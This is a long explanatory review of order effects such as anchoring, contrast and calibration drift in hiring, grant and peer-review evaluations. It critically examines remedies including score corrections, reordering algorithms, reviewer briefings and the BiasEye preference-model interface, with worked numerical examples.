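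The evidence on countermeasures is less consistent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links both incentives and debiasing attempts to weaker anchoring. In *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same work, a new experiment with 1,968 people confirmed the benefit of debiasing but not of incentives. Greater knowledge of the subject was also associated with weaker anchoring. A warning alone is probably not enough, judging by the repeated experiments in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024).

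### Early experiments on contrast between applicants

By 1970, psychologists were studying how interviewers evaluated a résumé after seeing better or worse ones. Wexley and colleagues (1972) and Landy and Bates (1973) examined contrast effects in employment interviews. Researchers disagreed about whether the effects were large enough to matter.

*Contrast effect in the interview* (Schuh, 1978) used a larger sample of practitioners. The 120 employment interviewers and 180 managers watched videotaped interviews with four MBA applicants for a management trainee post. The applicant of main interest came fourth, and Schuh balanced the order across three conditions. Contrast accounted for 6.5% of the variation in judgements of the first three applicants and 3.7% for the fourth. The applicant's own quality accounted for 8.7%, so Schuh concluded that contrast was nearly as important. He thought the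 effect was smaller for the fourth applicant because interviewers had got used to the range of applicants. The German interviews showed a similar decline.

The percentage of score variation that an effect explains depends heavily on which applicants the experimenter chooses. Suppose contrast raises or lowers every score by half a point. If a third of the applicants deserve a 3, a third a 5 and a third a 7, contrast accounts for about 9% of the variation that quality and contrast produce together. If all the applicants deserve a 5, it accounts for 100%, although the shift is still half a point. Two experiments can therefore give different estimates of the importance of contrast even when reviewers behave the same way in both.

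This also makes it hard to apply the early figures to real hiring. In Schuh's experiment, contrast explained about three quarters as much variation as the applicant's level for the first three applicants, and over 40% as much for the fourth. Squaring the effects that Radbruch and Schiprowski estimated gives corresponding ratios of about 7% for the German study grant and 27% for the consulting company. Contrast was clearly present in both the experiment and the real interviews, but quality mattered more relative to contrast in the interviews.

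### The Applied experiment

Applied is a hiring platform that grew out of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to policy. The team recruited about 150 reviewers on an online research platform and gave them answers that 80 real applicants had written to four work-related tasks. Each reviewer scored 100 anonymous answers from 1 to 5 stars, using a scoring guide and without seeing other reviewers' scores. Reviewers read all their answers to one task before starting the next, and the software shuffled the answers within each task separately for every reviewer.

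The same answer came first for some reviewers and last for others. The reference judgement for each answer was the average of its roughly 50 reviews.

Answers reviewed first received 3.52 stars on average, compared with 3.35 overall. This 0.17-star difference was as large as the gap between the applicants ranked 1st and 12th, or between the 12th, who was borderline for an interview, and the 29th, who would have been rejected. Answers reviewed first had an advantage in every task, so reviewers seem to have partly recalibrated each time the question changed.

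The scores also showed a contrast effect. Answers received lower scores immediately after one of the ten best answers to the task and higher scores after one of the ten worst. The increase after a poor answer was larger than the drop after an excellent one, and it extended to the second and third answers that followed. Contrast therefore cannot explain the advantage of going first, because on balance it favours later answers.

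Going first was a disadvantage in the Beijing grant competition because evaluators apparently started out strict, whereas the Applied reviewers started out generous. The Applied reviewers had a scoring guide and no grant money to protect, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. An organisation therefore cannot correct for calibration drift with a fixed bonus or penalty for early files, and would have to measure the drift among its own reviewers.

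Reviewers' scores also moved closer to the reference judgement with practice. On the first task, the average distance from it fell by about 17% between the first answer and the last. This shows greater agreement with the other reviewers, who could all share the same mistake, though the Behavioural Insights Team describes it as greater accuracy.

The team concluded that the solution was to randomise the order, as Applied already did. Shuffling stops the same applicant from going first with every reviewer, but each reviewer still favours whoever comes first by chance. With two or three reviewers per applicant, much of that luck would remain.

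### Anchoring on a first score

At computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then change the score. At one major conference in 2018, only 13% of scores changed. Reviewers may have been anchored to their first scores, or the replies may have been unconvincing.

To separate these possibilities, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* set out to produce a first score that was too low through no fault of the reviewer or the authors. The study used a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated figure. The 108 participants, all doctoral students or graduates in computing fields, each reviewed the paper in a half-hour video call. The control group saw the animation, in which the proposed method improved a rating by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The experimental group saw only its first frame, which showed an improvement of 0.02.

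After these participants submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to be surprised that they had not seen an animation and asked them to reload the page. The full figure then appeared, and they could revise their scores. Because the problem looked like a technical fault, they had no reason to punish the authors for it. If they did not anchor, their revised scores should match those of the control group.

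| Average score | Before the correction | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the control group. Participants closed the whole gap in their scores for strength of evidence, which the figure affected most directly, and about three quarters of the gap in the overall score.

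The trial could nevertheless have missed a substantial effect. The researchers planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the overall score, but the scores varied more than they expected, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 points or more. The frozen figure had lowered the overall score by only 0.5 points. Even if nobody had revised their score, the trial would have had little more than an even chance of detecting the anchoring.

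The result for the strength of the evidence is more informative. Before the correction, a randomly chosen control reviewer had a 64% chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the experimental group, counting ties as half. After the correction, the chance was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 59%. The interval excludes 64%, so reviewers did respond to the correction, but they could still have kept about half of the original bias.

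Confidence may also matter. Among the 13 participants in each group who were least confident in their review, the average overall score was 5.62 after the correction and 6.15 in the control group. More confident reviewers showed no difference. Because the groups were small, the researchers treat this as a reason for further study. They also note that reviewers whose colleagues can see the original score may defend it to protect their reputation, a pressure absent from the private video call.

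### Who speaks first in a discussion

When reviewers meet as a panel, the first opinion could anchor the whole group. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. The trial used 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. All reviewers submitted independent scores before discussing the papers in writing.

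For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most critical one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. They always asked both reviewers, because asking only one might have changed who took part as well as who spoke first. The reviewers did not know they were in an experiment.

The requests changed who opened the discussions. On the conference's six-point scale, the opening reviewers had initially given an average of 4.03 in the group with favourable openings and 2.76 in the group with critical ones. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance and is the opposite of what was expected. The 95% confidence interval ranges from an acceptance rate 8 percentage points higher with critical openings to one 1 point higher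 with favourable openings. The reviewer asked to start did so for only a little over half of the papers, which dilutes any effect, but a large advantage from a favourable opening is still unlikely.

Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. McGuire and colleagues found that the first solution proposed in a group predicted its decision better than the members' initial opinions did. However, people in their study chose when to speak, and assertive members may both speak first and get their way. The conference reviewers had also committed to a score before the discussion and could read each other's reviews, so the opening comment added little new information. Panels whose members talk before they score lack that protection, and the trial offers no direct evidence about them.

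Reviewers still influenced one another. Their scores moved closer together by about the same amount in both groups, and the reviewers who opened the discussion moved towards the average. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. Such convergence does not necessarily make a decision more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of medical care reviews in which discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers, but not between pairs who assessed the same care.

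### Experimental control and real decisions

The main advantage of these experiments is a comparison that real selection records lack. Radbruch and Schiprowski had to infer a candidate's quality from two other interviews, whereas the Applied reviewers scored identical answers in different positions. The peer-review trial also showed how reviewers rated the corrected paper when they had never given it a lower score. Organizers cannot learn this from a conference's records, because each reviewer either saw the original version first or did not.

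Short tasks leave out much of a real review. Someone who guesses the length of a river has no earlier cases to remember, no colleagues to persuade and no reason to return to the answer the next day. The Applied reviewers did not have to work with the people they selected. Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, as they did for the loan officers whose pay depended on telling good loans from bad ones, but payment for accuracy did not weaken the anchoring effect in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Real reviewers also get tired, work towards quotas and defend scores they have already made public, all of which could strengthen an order effect.

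Anchoring also depends on the answer format. In experiments by Röseler and colleagues, it was strong when people typed a number freely, but there was no evidence of it when they chose between two options. Most reviewers use a short scale with a description of each score, which falls somewhere between the two. An anchoring effect measured in kilometres or dollars is therefore a poor guide to how far an anchor would move a score on a 1-to-5 scale.

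## Remedies tested on recorded, simulated and reordered sequences

An organisation that finds order effects among its reviewers can correct their scores afterwards, change the order of the files, warn the reviewers or collect more scores for each applicant. Researchers have tried versions of each, mostly using stored records, simulations or low-stakes tasks, because an experiment on real applicants could deprive someone of a place.

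### Correction and reordering with a classifier

Echterhoff and colleagues analysed 26,174 admissions decisions by 117 academic reviewers for a graduate programme at a large American university. The decisions formed 5,814 sequences, with an average of about 4.5 files per sequence. Reviewers chose the order in which they reviewed files and scored each applicant from 0 to 3. The researchers counted a score of 2 or 3 as an acceptance and used the admissions committee's final decision as the reference judgement.

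They also trained a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups from labelled examples. It separated admitted from rejected applicants using 305 features, such as grades. Distance from the boundary serves as a measure of confidence, because files near it are borderline cases. The classifier had no information about the order of the files, so they assumed it was free of order effects.

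The longer a reviewer had gone without accepting anyone, the less the classifier's predictions supported the reviewer's next decision. Echterhoff and colleagues took this as a sign that a run of weak applicants makes the next one look good, so that reviewers accept people they should reject. They fitted a decay function to the pattern:

f(x) = λe^(−λx)

Here x is the number of decisions since the last acceptance, and λ sets how fast the function falls. They put the probability that the reviewer is anchored at 1 − f(x). If λ were 0.2, this probability would be 80% straight after an acceptance, 93% after five rejections and 99% after fifteen. For each past decision, the program makes a random draw with this probability to settle whether the reviewer counts as anchored. It then applies a rule:

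adjusted decision = (anchored AND classifier accepts) OR reviewer accepts

A second remedy changes the order before anyone decides. Because a live trial on admissions would have raised ethical concerns, the researchers tested it with online workers, who read customer reviews of products and said whether each product interested them. The 90 workers made 3,570 decisions in 145 sequences. The reference judgement was the customer's star rating, which the workers could not see.

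The reordering system has two parts. The first is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that keeps a running summary of earlier steps. It learns to predict the worker's next decision from the worker's past decisions and the classifier's predictions. The researchers treat its summary as the worker's "anchoring state". The second part picks the next item from those the worker has not yet seen. It uses reinforcement learning, adjusting its choices by trial and error to earn a higher reward, which rises as the numbers in the anchoring state fall.

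The training does not ensure that these numbers measure anchoring. The network learns whatever summary helps it predict decisions, and that summary could include the worker's taste or general strictness. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the state is hard to interpret and that they cannot easily tell what strategy the system uses to order the items.

The study compared two reinforcement learning methods, a deep Q-network and an actor-critic method, with random order and a simple rule that alternated strong and weak items. The table gives the share of decisions that agreed with the reference judgement.

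| | Applicants the committee rejected | Applicants the committee admitted | Negative product reviews | Positive product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no remedy | 84% | 90% | 81% | 58% |
| People, after the adjustment rule | 84% | 97% | 87% | 67% |
| People, alternating order | – | – | 84% | 74% |
| People, order from the deep Q-network | – | – | 89% | 76% |
| People, order from the actor-critic method | – | – | 89% | 71% |
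| Classifier alone | 99% | 98% | 76% | 99% |

Overall, the adjustment rule raised agreement by about 2% on admissions and 5% on products. Both learned orders raised it by about 7% on products, compared with 3% for simple alternation.

### What the bias measure picks up

Echterhoff and colleagues also report that their remedies reduced bias. They measured bias as the correlation between the current decision (1 for an acceptance, 0 for a rejection) and the number of decisions since the last acceptance. It was −0.25 for admissions and −0.22 for products in random order. The adjustment rule changed these values to −0.24 and −0.14, and the better of the two learned orders changed the product value to −0.15.

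The negative correlations mean that reviewers who had gone longer without accepting anyone were less likely to accept the next applicant. A contrast effect would instead produce a positive correlation, because applicants would look better after a longer run of rejections and be more likely to be accepted.

Differences in strictness can produce this result without any order effect. Suppose one reviewer accepts 50% of files and another accepts 10%, both purely at random. On average, the lenient reviewer has made one rejection since the last acceptance and the strict reviewer has made nine. If a researcher pools equal numbers of decisions from both, most of the long runs come from the strict reviewer, who also rarely accepts anyone:

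- The average run is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, and the average acceptance rate is 0.3.
- The covariance is ½ × (1 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.1) − 5 × 0.3 = −0.8.
- The variance of the run length is 62, and the variance of the decisions is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
- The correlation is −0.8 / √(62 × 0.21) ≈ −0.22.

This is close to both reported values, although neither reviewer's decisions depend on the order. The admissions sequences were short, but the same two reviewers still produce a correlation of about −0.17 if the count restarts every five files. Strict reviewers could also explain why the classifier disagreed more after long runs of rejections, since they would often reject applicants whom the committee later admitted.

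Order may still have affected the admissions reviewers' decisions, but this measure cannot reveal it. Radbruch and Schiprowski controlled for each evaluator's other decisions for this reason. Their interviews were also in nearly random order, whereas the American reviewers could read similar files together.

Reordering also changes the measure of bias even when nobody's judgement changes. If a perfectly accurate reviewer sees strong and weak items in strict alternation, every rejection directly follows an acceptance and every acceptance follows exactly one rejection, so the correlation is +1. Mixing strong and weak items more evenly therefore pushes a negative correlation towards zero, which Echterhoff and colleagues would count as less bias. *AMEL* (2026), a test of AI judges, has a similar problem. Interleaving the items removed a drift towards "no", but without interleaving the clearly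 negative items came last anyway.

### Where the extra agreement comes from

The gains in agreement do not depend on the correlation, but they have other problems. The researchers were concerned that reviewers accept weak applicants after many rejections, but the printed rule can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it cannot correct those decisions. The admissions results are consistent with this, since agreement on applicants the committee rejected stayed at 84%. On products, however, agreement on negative reviews rose from 81% to 87%, which the printed rule cannot achieve because it never creates a new rejection. Either the researchers ran a different rule, or the two percentages come from different sets of decisions.

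The gain on admissions is also weak evidence that the decay function identifies anchored decisions. The classifier's predictions matched the committee's decisions in 98% of cases, so when it predicted admission for someone a reviewer had rejected, the committee had usually admitted that person. Overturning such rejections at random would therefore also have raised agreement with the committee. A fair test would compare the decay function with a rule that makes the same number of changes without using the run length.

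By this standard, the classifier alone did much better than the adjusted human decisions, which would make replacing the reviewers with it the best remedy for admissions. But the classifier had learned from committee decisions, and the committee had relied on the reviewers' recommendations. If an order effect swayed a reviewer and the committee followed the recommendation, the mistake would count as correct under the reference judgement. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that its influence is hard to estimate. The applicant data also included the quality of the statement of purpose, which a human reader may have rated.

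For products, the customers' ratings did not depend on the workers' decisions, but the workers answered a different question from the customers. Someone who dislikes crime novels can sensibly say no after reading a glowing review of one. The researchers deliberately chose a task that depends on taste, so a worker who disagrees with the star rating has not necessarily made an error.

If the learned orders did improve agreement, a contrast effect may have helped. A glowing review looks better after a poor one, and a poor review looks worse after a glowing one, so alternating them would push both answers towards the star rating. For a borderline item, the same contrast would shift the answer up or down depending on the item before it. An order that improves agreement on clear cases could therefore make decisions less reliable on borderline ones, where an order effect is most likely to change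 the outcome.

### Correction from the scores alone

A method that does not need a classifier comes from Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*. They assume that reviewers score each item by its standing among the items seen so far, and they work backwards from the scores to the true ranking. In their main model, the score of item number t is

score = r / (t + 1) + error

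where r is the item's rank among the first t items, counting from the worst. The first item always has rank 1, so apart from error it receives ½ whatever its quality. The second receives ⅓ if it is worse than the first and ⅔ if it is better. As the reviewer sees more items, the score approaches the item's true percentile.

Wang and Pananjady prove that, if all orders are equally likely, these scores minimise the expected squared error in estimating each item's final rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. A careful reviewer with no knowledge of the pool can therefore still score items in the wrong order.

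Suppose files A to E arrive in alphabetical order, with A the worst and D the best.

| File | True rank (5 is best) | Rank when scored | Score without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| D | 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| E | 2 | 2 of 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The raw scores put E below A, although E is better. The correction takes the scores in order of arrival and finds the rank among the candidates so far that best matches each one. B's 0.67 matches rank 2 of 2, so B goes above A. C and then D go to the top. E's 0.33 matches rank 2 of 5, the second-lowest, so E goes between A and B, and the ranking is correct. A program can do this as the scores arrive.

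A different formula for the scores would not solve the problem. Suppose a reviewer's score depends only on an item's position and its rank among the items seen so far, and a better rank always means a higher score. The first item then gets the same score whatever its quality. Consider a sequence of four items. If the first is the worst and the last is the second worst, the first item's score must be lower than the score a last item gets for ranking second worst. If the first is the best and the last is the second best, the first item's score must be higher than the score a last item gets for ranking second best. Both conditions cannot hold, because ranking second best must earn a higher score than ranking second worst. Any formula of this kind will therefore compare some items wrongly in some orders.

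### Experiments with circles

Wang and Pananjady tested whether people score this way by asking online workers to judge the sizes of circles. The workers saw one circle at a time and placed it in one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. They could not return to earlier circles, and they earned more money for accurate answers.

In one experiment, 240 workers judged five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores were closer together at the start, when workers had little to compare. The two smallest circles scored lower when they came later, and the largest scored slightly higher. This may be one reason why going first can be an advantage in one selection process and a disadvantage in another.

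Another experiment showed how strongly earlier items affected the scores of later ones. Fifty workers judged five large circles after seeing either five small circles or the same five large ones. The large circles averaged 8.99 out of 10 after the small circles and 6.78 after the large ones.

The researchers then tested the order in the example above, in which the smallest circle comes first and the second smallest comes last. Only 10 of 50 workers gave the last circle a higher score than the first. When asked at the end, 25 of the 50 correctly remembered which was larger, but 16 of those 25 had scored the pair the wrong way round, so poor memory cannot explain all the errors. When the researchers swapped the two circles, so that the smallest came last, 49 of 50 workers scored the pair correctly.

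### How well the correction works

If scores contain no error and follow the model, the correction recovers the true ranking exactly. If scores have errors of up to δ on the 0-to-1 scale and items appear in random order, the correction places items, on average, at most a constant times δn positions from their true places in a list of n. Wang and Pananjady prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in general. The raw ranking has no such guarantee for early items, and in a long list the first item can be expected to miss its true place by a substantial fraction of the list, however small the errors are. In simulations with 100 items, the correction greatly reduced this early error.

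All of this depends on the reviewer having no prior sense of the scale. Even in the circle experiments, workers gave the first circle a higher score when it was larger, perhaps because the instructions or the screen size gave them a reference point. Suppose an experienced reviewer who knows the scale sees five files in order from worst to best and correctly scores them 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. The correction would rank the second file below the first, because 0.33 matches rank 1 of 2. It would then put the third and fourth files below the first as well, so the worst file would finish second best.

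Wang and Pananjady account for a reviewer's prior experience by assuming that the reviewer has already seen n₀ items and replacing t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1. The larger n₀ is, the less the method changes the raw ranking. They suggest estimating n₀ from exercises with a known ranking, or choosing the value that brings two reviewers' corrected rankings closest together, but they leave the details to future work.

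In their own data, when workers saw all possible orders equally often, the raw scores ranked the circles well and the correction tended to make the ranking worse, especially with a small n₀. The correction helped in the two experiments where the researchers had chosen orders likely to mislead, although in the ten-circle experiment it helped only with a suitable n₀. An organisation that already shuffles its files will mostly have ordinary orders, for which the correction may do more harm than good.

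The model also leaves out the main finding from the German interviews, the extra influence of the previous candidate. It gives all earlier items equal weight and, in its error-free form, always ranks neighbouring items correctly. The method therefore corrects for a reviewer who is still learning the scale, but not for sequential contrast. It also does not suit reviewers who revise their scores at the end, as the evaluators for the German study grant do, because the final score no longer reflects only what the reviewer had seen when they reached that item.

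Wang and Pananjady advise against automatically replacing raw scores with corrected rankings. In hiring, they would treat a conflict between the two as a reason to look at the candidate again.

### Four remedies for interviews

Radbruch and Schiprowski examined one remedy in practice and explored three others by simulation or argument. From January 2023, the German study grant programme added a short text on contrast effects to evaluators' pre-interview briefing. The text explained the effect and illustrated it with the programme's own figures. It also advised evaluators to concentrate on the selection criteria, review the applicants in a different order when settling final ratings, and consider the circumstances of each interview.

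The briefing had no detectable benefit. In the workshops before the change, a "yes" for the previous applicant lowered the next applicant's chance of a "yes" by about 5 percentage points. Afterwards the drop was about 8 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A comparison with the same months in earlier years gave a similar result.

Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that the briefing did not reduce the effect by half or more. Their estimates clearly support this when they measure the previous applicant's quality by the other evaluators' ratings. The estimates based on votes are less precise, and only one of the four excludes a reduction of half at the 95% level. The briefing may still have had a smaller benefit. The study also tested only a few lines in a general briefing, so it does not rule out a benefit from prompts at the moment of scoring.

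The second remedy uses the finding that contrast is stronger between similar applicants. A program starts each sequence with a random applicant, then repeatedly adds the one who is least similar to the last applicant, relative to the applicant before that. Radbruch and Schiprowski estimate that this would weaken the autocorrelation by about 40% using all four traits from their earlier comparison, or by about 20% using gender alone.

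No evaluator has worked through these reordered sequences. The researchers counted how many neighbouring pairs would be similar in the new order and applied the effects they had already estimated for such pairs. The 40% estimate therefore depends on two assumptions: that similarity itself strengthens the contrast, and that evaluators would behave the same way under the new schedule. The method has a practical advantage over the one that Echterhoff and colleagues propose, because it doesn't require predicting who is good. However, the organisation would have to schedule people by characteristics such as gender and migration background.

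A third approach is to leave the bias in each interview and average over more interviews. This works only if a different person precedes the candidate each time. At present, each candidate has three assessments, two of which can follow another candidate's. The spread in the average quality of the preceding candidates shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes about four times as many, or eight. Adding the one unaffected assessment makes nine. Simulations by Radbruch and Schiprowski give about ten.

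That would add 196 hours of interviewing to the grant programme's two-day workshop with eight evaluators, because each of the 48 applicants would have seven more 35-minute interviews.

Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest flagging an assessment if it followed an unusually strong or weak candidate and could decide the outcome, so that the extra effort goes to the cases that need it. Suppose a grant applicant has one "yes" vote and needs a second, and another evaluator gave a 7, just below the threshold for a "yes", straight after interviewing an outstanding applicant. The committee could discuss that rating or arrange another interview. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more distorted decisions but create more unnecessary work.

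Echterhoff and colleagues also propose flagging potentially anchored decisions as an alternative to changing them automatically. Flagged decisions would go to another reviewer, back to the same one, or to someone who oversees the reviews. None of these studies tested whether a second look at flagged cases leads to better decisions. Reviewers who look again at their own scores might just confirm them, or might infer from the flag which way to change them.

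### Reviewers who stop before the end

The remedies so far assume that someone assesses every applicant. In *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023) consider what happens when some applicants are never assessed. Their model draws on four months with a large European company, where human resources officers screened large pools of applicants, spending about a minute on each application. The officers chose the order from the hiring platform's options, such as sorting by last name. Some went through the whole pool, while others stopped once they had enough people who met the basic requirements.

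The model compares two kinds of search for k candidates. A full search scores everyone and takes the best k. A partial search takes the first k who reach a minimum score and then stops. Both can include a quota for a protected group.

In a partial search, position can matter even if every score is accurate. Suppose 60 of 120 applicants meet the requirements and the officer stops after finding six. In a random order, this takes about 12 files on average. A suitable applicant in 50th place has almost no chance of being read, however good the application. Shuffling gives all 60 the same 10% chance of selection, whereas sorting by last name favours the same part of the alphabet each time. Correcting the scores can't help, because most applicants are never scored.

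Alvarez and colleagues simulated pools of 120 applicants for six places, running each setting 10,000 times. When the pool contained many strong applicants, partial and full searches selected people of nearly the same quality, but mostly different people. When strong applicants were rare and the minimum score was high, the officer had to read further and the two searches chose more of the same people. A list already sorted roughly by quality also made a partial search almost as good as a full one.

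They then added fatigue in two versions. The screener's scores either become more erratic with each file, or become lower and only slightly more erratic. Both versions violate individual fairness, because similar applicants are no longer treated similarly, even when the selected group meets its quota. In a pool with few strong applicants, a tired screener who stopped early sometimes chose better people than one who read every file.

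That last result depends on a strong assumption about fatigue. The simulated screener never takes a break, and fatigue only accumulates. By the 120th file, the typical random error in one version of the simulation is about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the other version scores have dropped by about the same amount on average. In the experiment on the Applied hiring platform, by contrast, reviewers' scores moved closer to the reference judgement as they worked through the first task. Alvarez and colleagues offer their simulation as a tool for exploring such assumptions, and its figures don't come from real screeners.

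The best order depends on whether reviewers assess every applicant. If they do, giving each reviewer a separate random order spreads the effects of position across applicants. If they stop early, sorting by predicted quality helps them find stronger applicants sooner, but the prediction program then largely determines whose applications they read.

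## A user study of an interface that learns the reviewer's preferences

Flagging a doubtful score leaves the decision with the reviewer, but it helps only if reviewers use the flags well. Liu and colleagues built BiasEye to show reviewers where their scores seem inconsistent, and had 20 students screen applications with it.

The researchers based the design on interviews with seven reviewers. They asked general questions about admissions and specific ones about biases, such as whether the order of the applications might affect an assessment. Answers to such leading questions show that reviewers recognise a problem, but not how often it occurs. The researchers concluded that some interviewees were unaware of bias in their own scores or underestimated it, so they wanted the software to reveal inconsistencies that a reviewer would not look for.

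### What the reviewer sees

A version of ChatGPT first extracts facts such as grades, prizes and publications from each résumé, and people check its output. The reviewer then scores each applicant from 1 to 5 in four sections: education, competitions, honours and other activities. The reviewer can also open the original documents.

A panel beside each file shows 12 statistics for all applicants, including school rankings, class ranks and publication counts. A dot marks the current applicant's place in each distribution. Someone who has just read three outstanding files can see that the fourth applicant is average for the group rather than weak. Liu and colleagues hoped this would prevent contrast effects and stop reviewers from relying too much on the latest few files.

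The preference model appears later, on a summary page. The reviewer picks a section and selects some scores they trust, and the model uses these to predict a score for every applicant. A table lists the predictions beside the reviewer's own scores, along with the time spent on each section. In a separate chart, each applicant is a numbered circle with an outer ring for the reviewer's score and an inner ring for the prediction. The colour of the number shows whether the reviewer's score is higher than the prediction, lower or about the same. Similar applicants appear close together. The page also lists the ten attributes with the most weight in the model, but it does not explain individual predictions. The reviewer can then reread a file and change the score.

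### From scores to predictions

The preference model is a Ranking SVM, a support vector machine that learns from pairs of items. *Podium*, by Wall, Das and colleagues, had already used this method in a tool that lets people drag a few table rows into their preferred order and see which attributes could explain that order.

For each pair of applicants, the model receives the difference between their attributes, dᵢ − dⱼ, and a label for which one the reviewer scored higher. It searches for weights w, one per attribute, that make w · (dᵢ − dⱼ) positive whenever the reviewer preferred applicant i. If several sets of weights do this, it uses the one that separates the two kinds of pairs by the widest margin. If the reviewer's preferences contradict each other, it allows some errors.

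The same weights give each applicant a single number, the dot product of weights and attributes:

v = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ

Here a₁ to aₘ are the applicant's attributes. BiasEye then rescales the values of v to fit the scoring scale. The lowest v becomes a prediction half a point below the lowest training score, and the highest v becomes a prediction half a point above the highest training score.

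BiasEye needs at least seven training scores, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer trusts their scores for applicants P and Q, and leaves out their early score for R. Each applicant has two attributes, which run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Applicant | Class rank | English test | Reviewer's score | v | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
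| Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

P and Q differ by 0.4 in class rank and 0.2 in English. The widest margin comes from weights in the same proportion, so class rank gets a weight of 2 and English a weight of 1. R's weighted sum, v, is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.1, which is 70% of the way from Q to P. If the stretch is even, R's predicted score is 1.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6. The reviewer gave R a 2, so the chart marks the score as lower than predicted. The scores for P and Q also differ from their predictions by half a point each, but only because of the stretch.

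A Ranking SVM learns which applicant is better, not by how much, so the size of a mismatch depends partly on who else is in the pile. Suppose the pile also contains S, who has the maximum of 1 on both attributes and whose score the reviewer did not use for training. S has a v of 3.0 and now receives the top prediction of 4.5. R's prediction drops to 2.8, which halves the mismatch, although neither R's file nor the reviewer's judgement has changed. This resembles a contrast effect, since adding an outstanding applicant lowered the prediction for a weaker one.

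Ties cause another difficulty. A reviewer who spreads 40 applicants over five scores creates at least 140 tied pairs out of 780. The rule printed in Liu and colleagues' paper turns each tie into two contradictory preferences, one favouring each applicant, and the fitted model is a compromise between them. One of the four visualisation experts who tried Podium asked for a way to enter ties.

### When the model learns the distortion

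The model uses only the reviewer's scores, which include any order effects, and has no record of how the reviewer would have judged each file in isolation. Suppose P came straight after an outstanding applicant and got a 2, while Q came straight after a very weak one and got a 3. The reviewer now seems to prefer Q, so the weights become −2 and −1 and the predictions run from 1.5 to 3.5. The prediction for R is 2.1, close to the reviewer's score of 2, so the flag disappears.

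The reversal is complete because there is only one pair. With dozens of scores, errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, and the model might pick out individual scores that an order effect had distorted. However, errors that correlate with an attribute do not cancel out. If a reviewer starts out strict and the first files come from the best schools, the model will learn that this reviewer cares little about school rankings. The halo effect creates the same problem. BiasEye includes class rank among the attributes for all four sections, so if good grades make a reviewer generous about honours, the model will treat that generosity as a preference.

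When choosing training scores, 13 of 19 participants left out the first 5 to 10 applicants because they felt they had been stricter or more lenient at the start. This is a sensible precaution against early calibration drift, but it does not address contrast effects between neighbouring files later on, which weakened but did not disappear in the German grant interviews.

Five other participants picked typical examples of each score by hand. The remaining participant trained the model on every applicant, kept only those on whom the model agreed with him, and trained it again. Agreement rose, but he had removed the applicants on whom they disagreed, so the increase did not show that his scoring had become more consistent.

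BiasEye's model uses attributes of the applicant but not the file's position, the previous applicant or the time of day, so it can flag a score as unusual but cannot attribute it to the order. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a statistical model of how people rate, includes the scoring order. It lets a rater's severity and consistency change over the sequence, whereas the model it extends would give the same results if a rater's items were shuffled. It also estimates how closely two raters agree after adjusting for their biases, and lets that agreement change too. Such a model could help separate drift from preference if raters saw the items in different orders. If they all saw the same order, shared drift would look like a difference in quality between items.

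### How the study worked

Half of the 20 students had helped screen more than 20 applications before. Each scored 40 past applications to a master's programme in information science, as if a professor had asked them to make a first selection. To save time, the researchers removed personal statements and letters of recommendation. They stressed fairness to individual applicants and the seriousness of inconsistent results, but did not tell participants the study was about cognitive bias. They also encouraged them to aim for an average score of 3 in each section.

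| | Phase one, 50–70 minutes | Phase two, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Files and scoring page | Adds the summary page and predictions |
| BiasEye group | Files and scoring page, group statistics and publication levels | Adds the summary page and predictions |

The researchers excluded one BiasEye user who finished phase one in 30 minutes and one member of the comparison group whose log was corrupted. This left nine people in each group for the statistical analysis.

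Besides the statistics panel, the BiasEye group had another advantage over the comparison group: it saw how prestigious each journal or conference was. The comparison group could look up rankings on a website, but three of its ten members never did, and six of the other seven gave up after about 20 applications. BiasEye's users may have done better because they had this information at hand, without becoming any more aware of bias. Reviewers who stop checking school rankings halfway through may also judge the second half by a different standard, so an inconvenient tool could cause calibration drift.

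In phase two, both groups received the preference model and another 20 minutes with their scores, and by then they knew the whole pool. Nobody reconsidered their scores without the model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the model's predictions from the effect of reconsidering.

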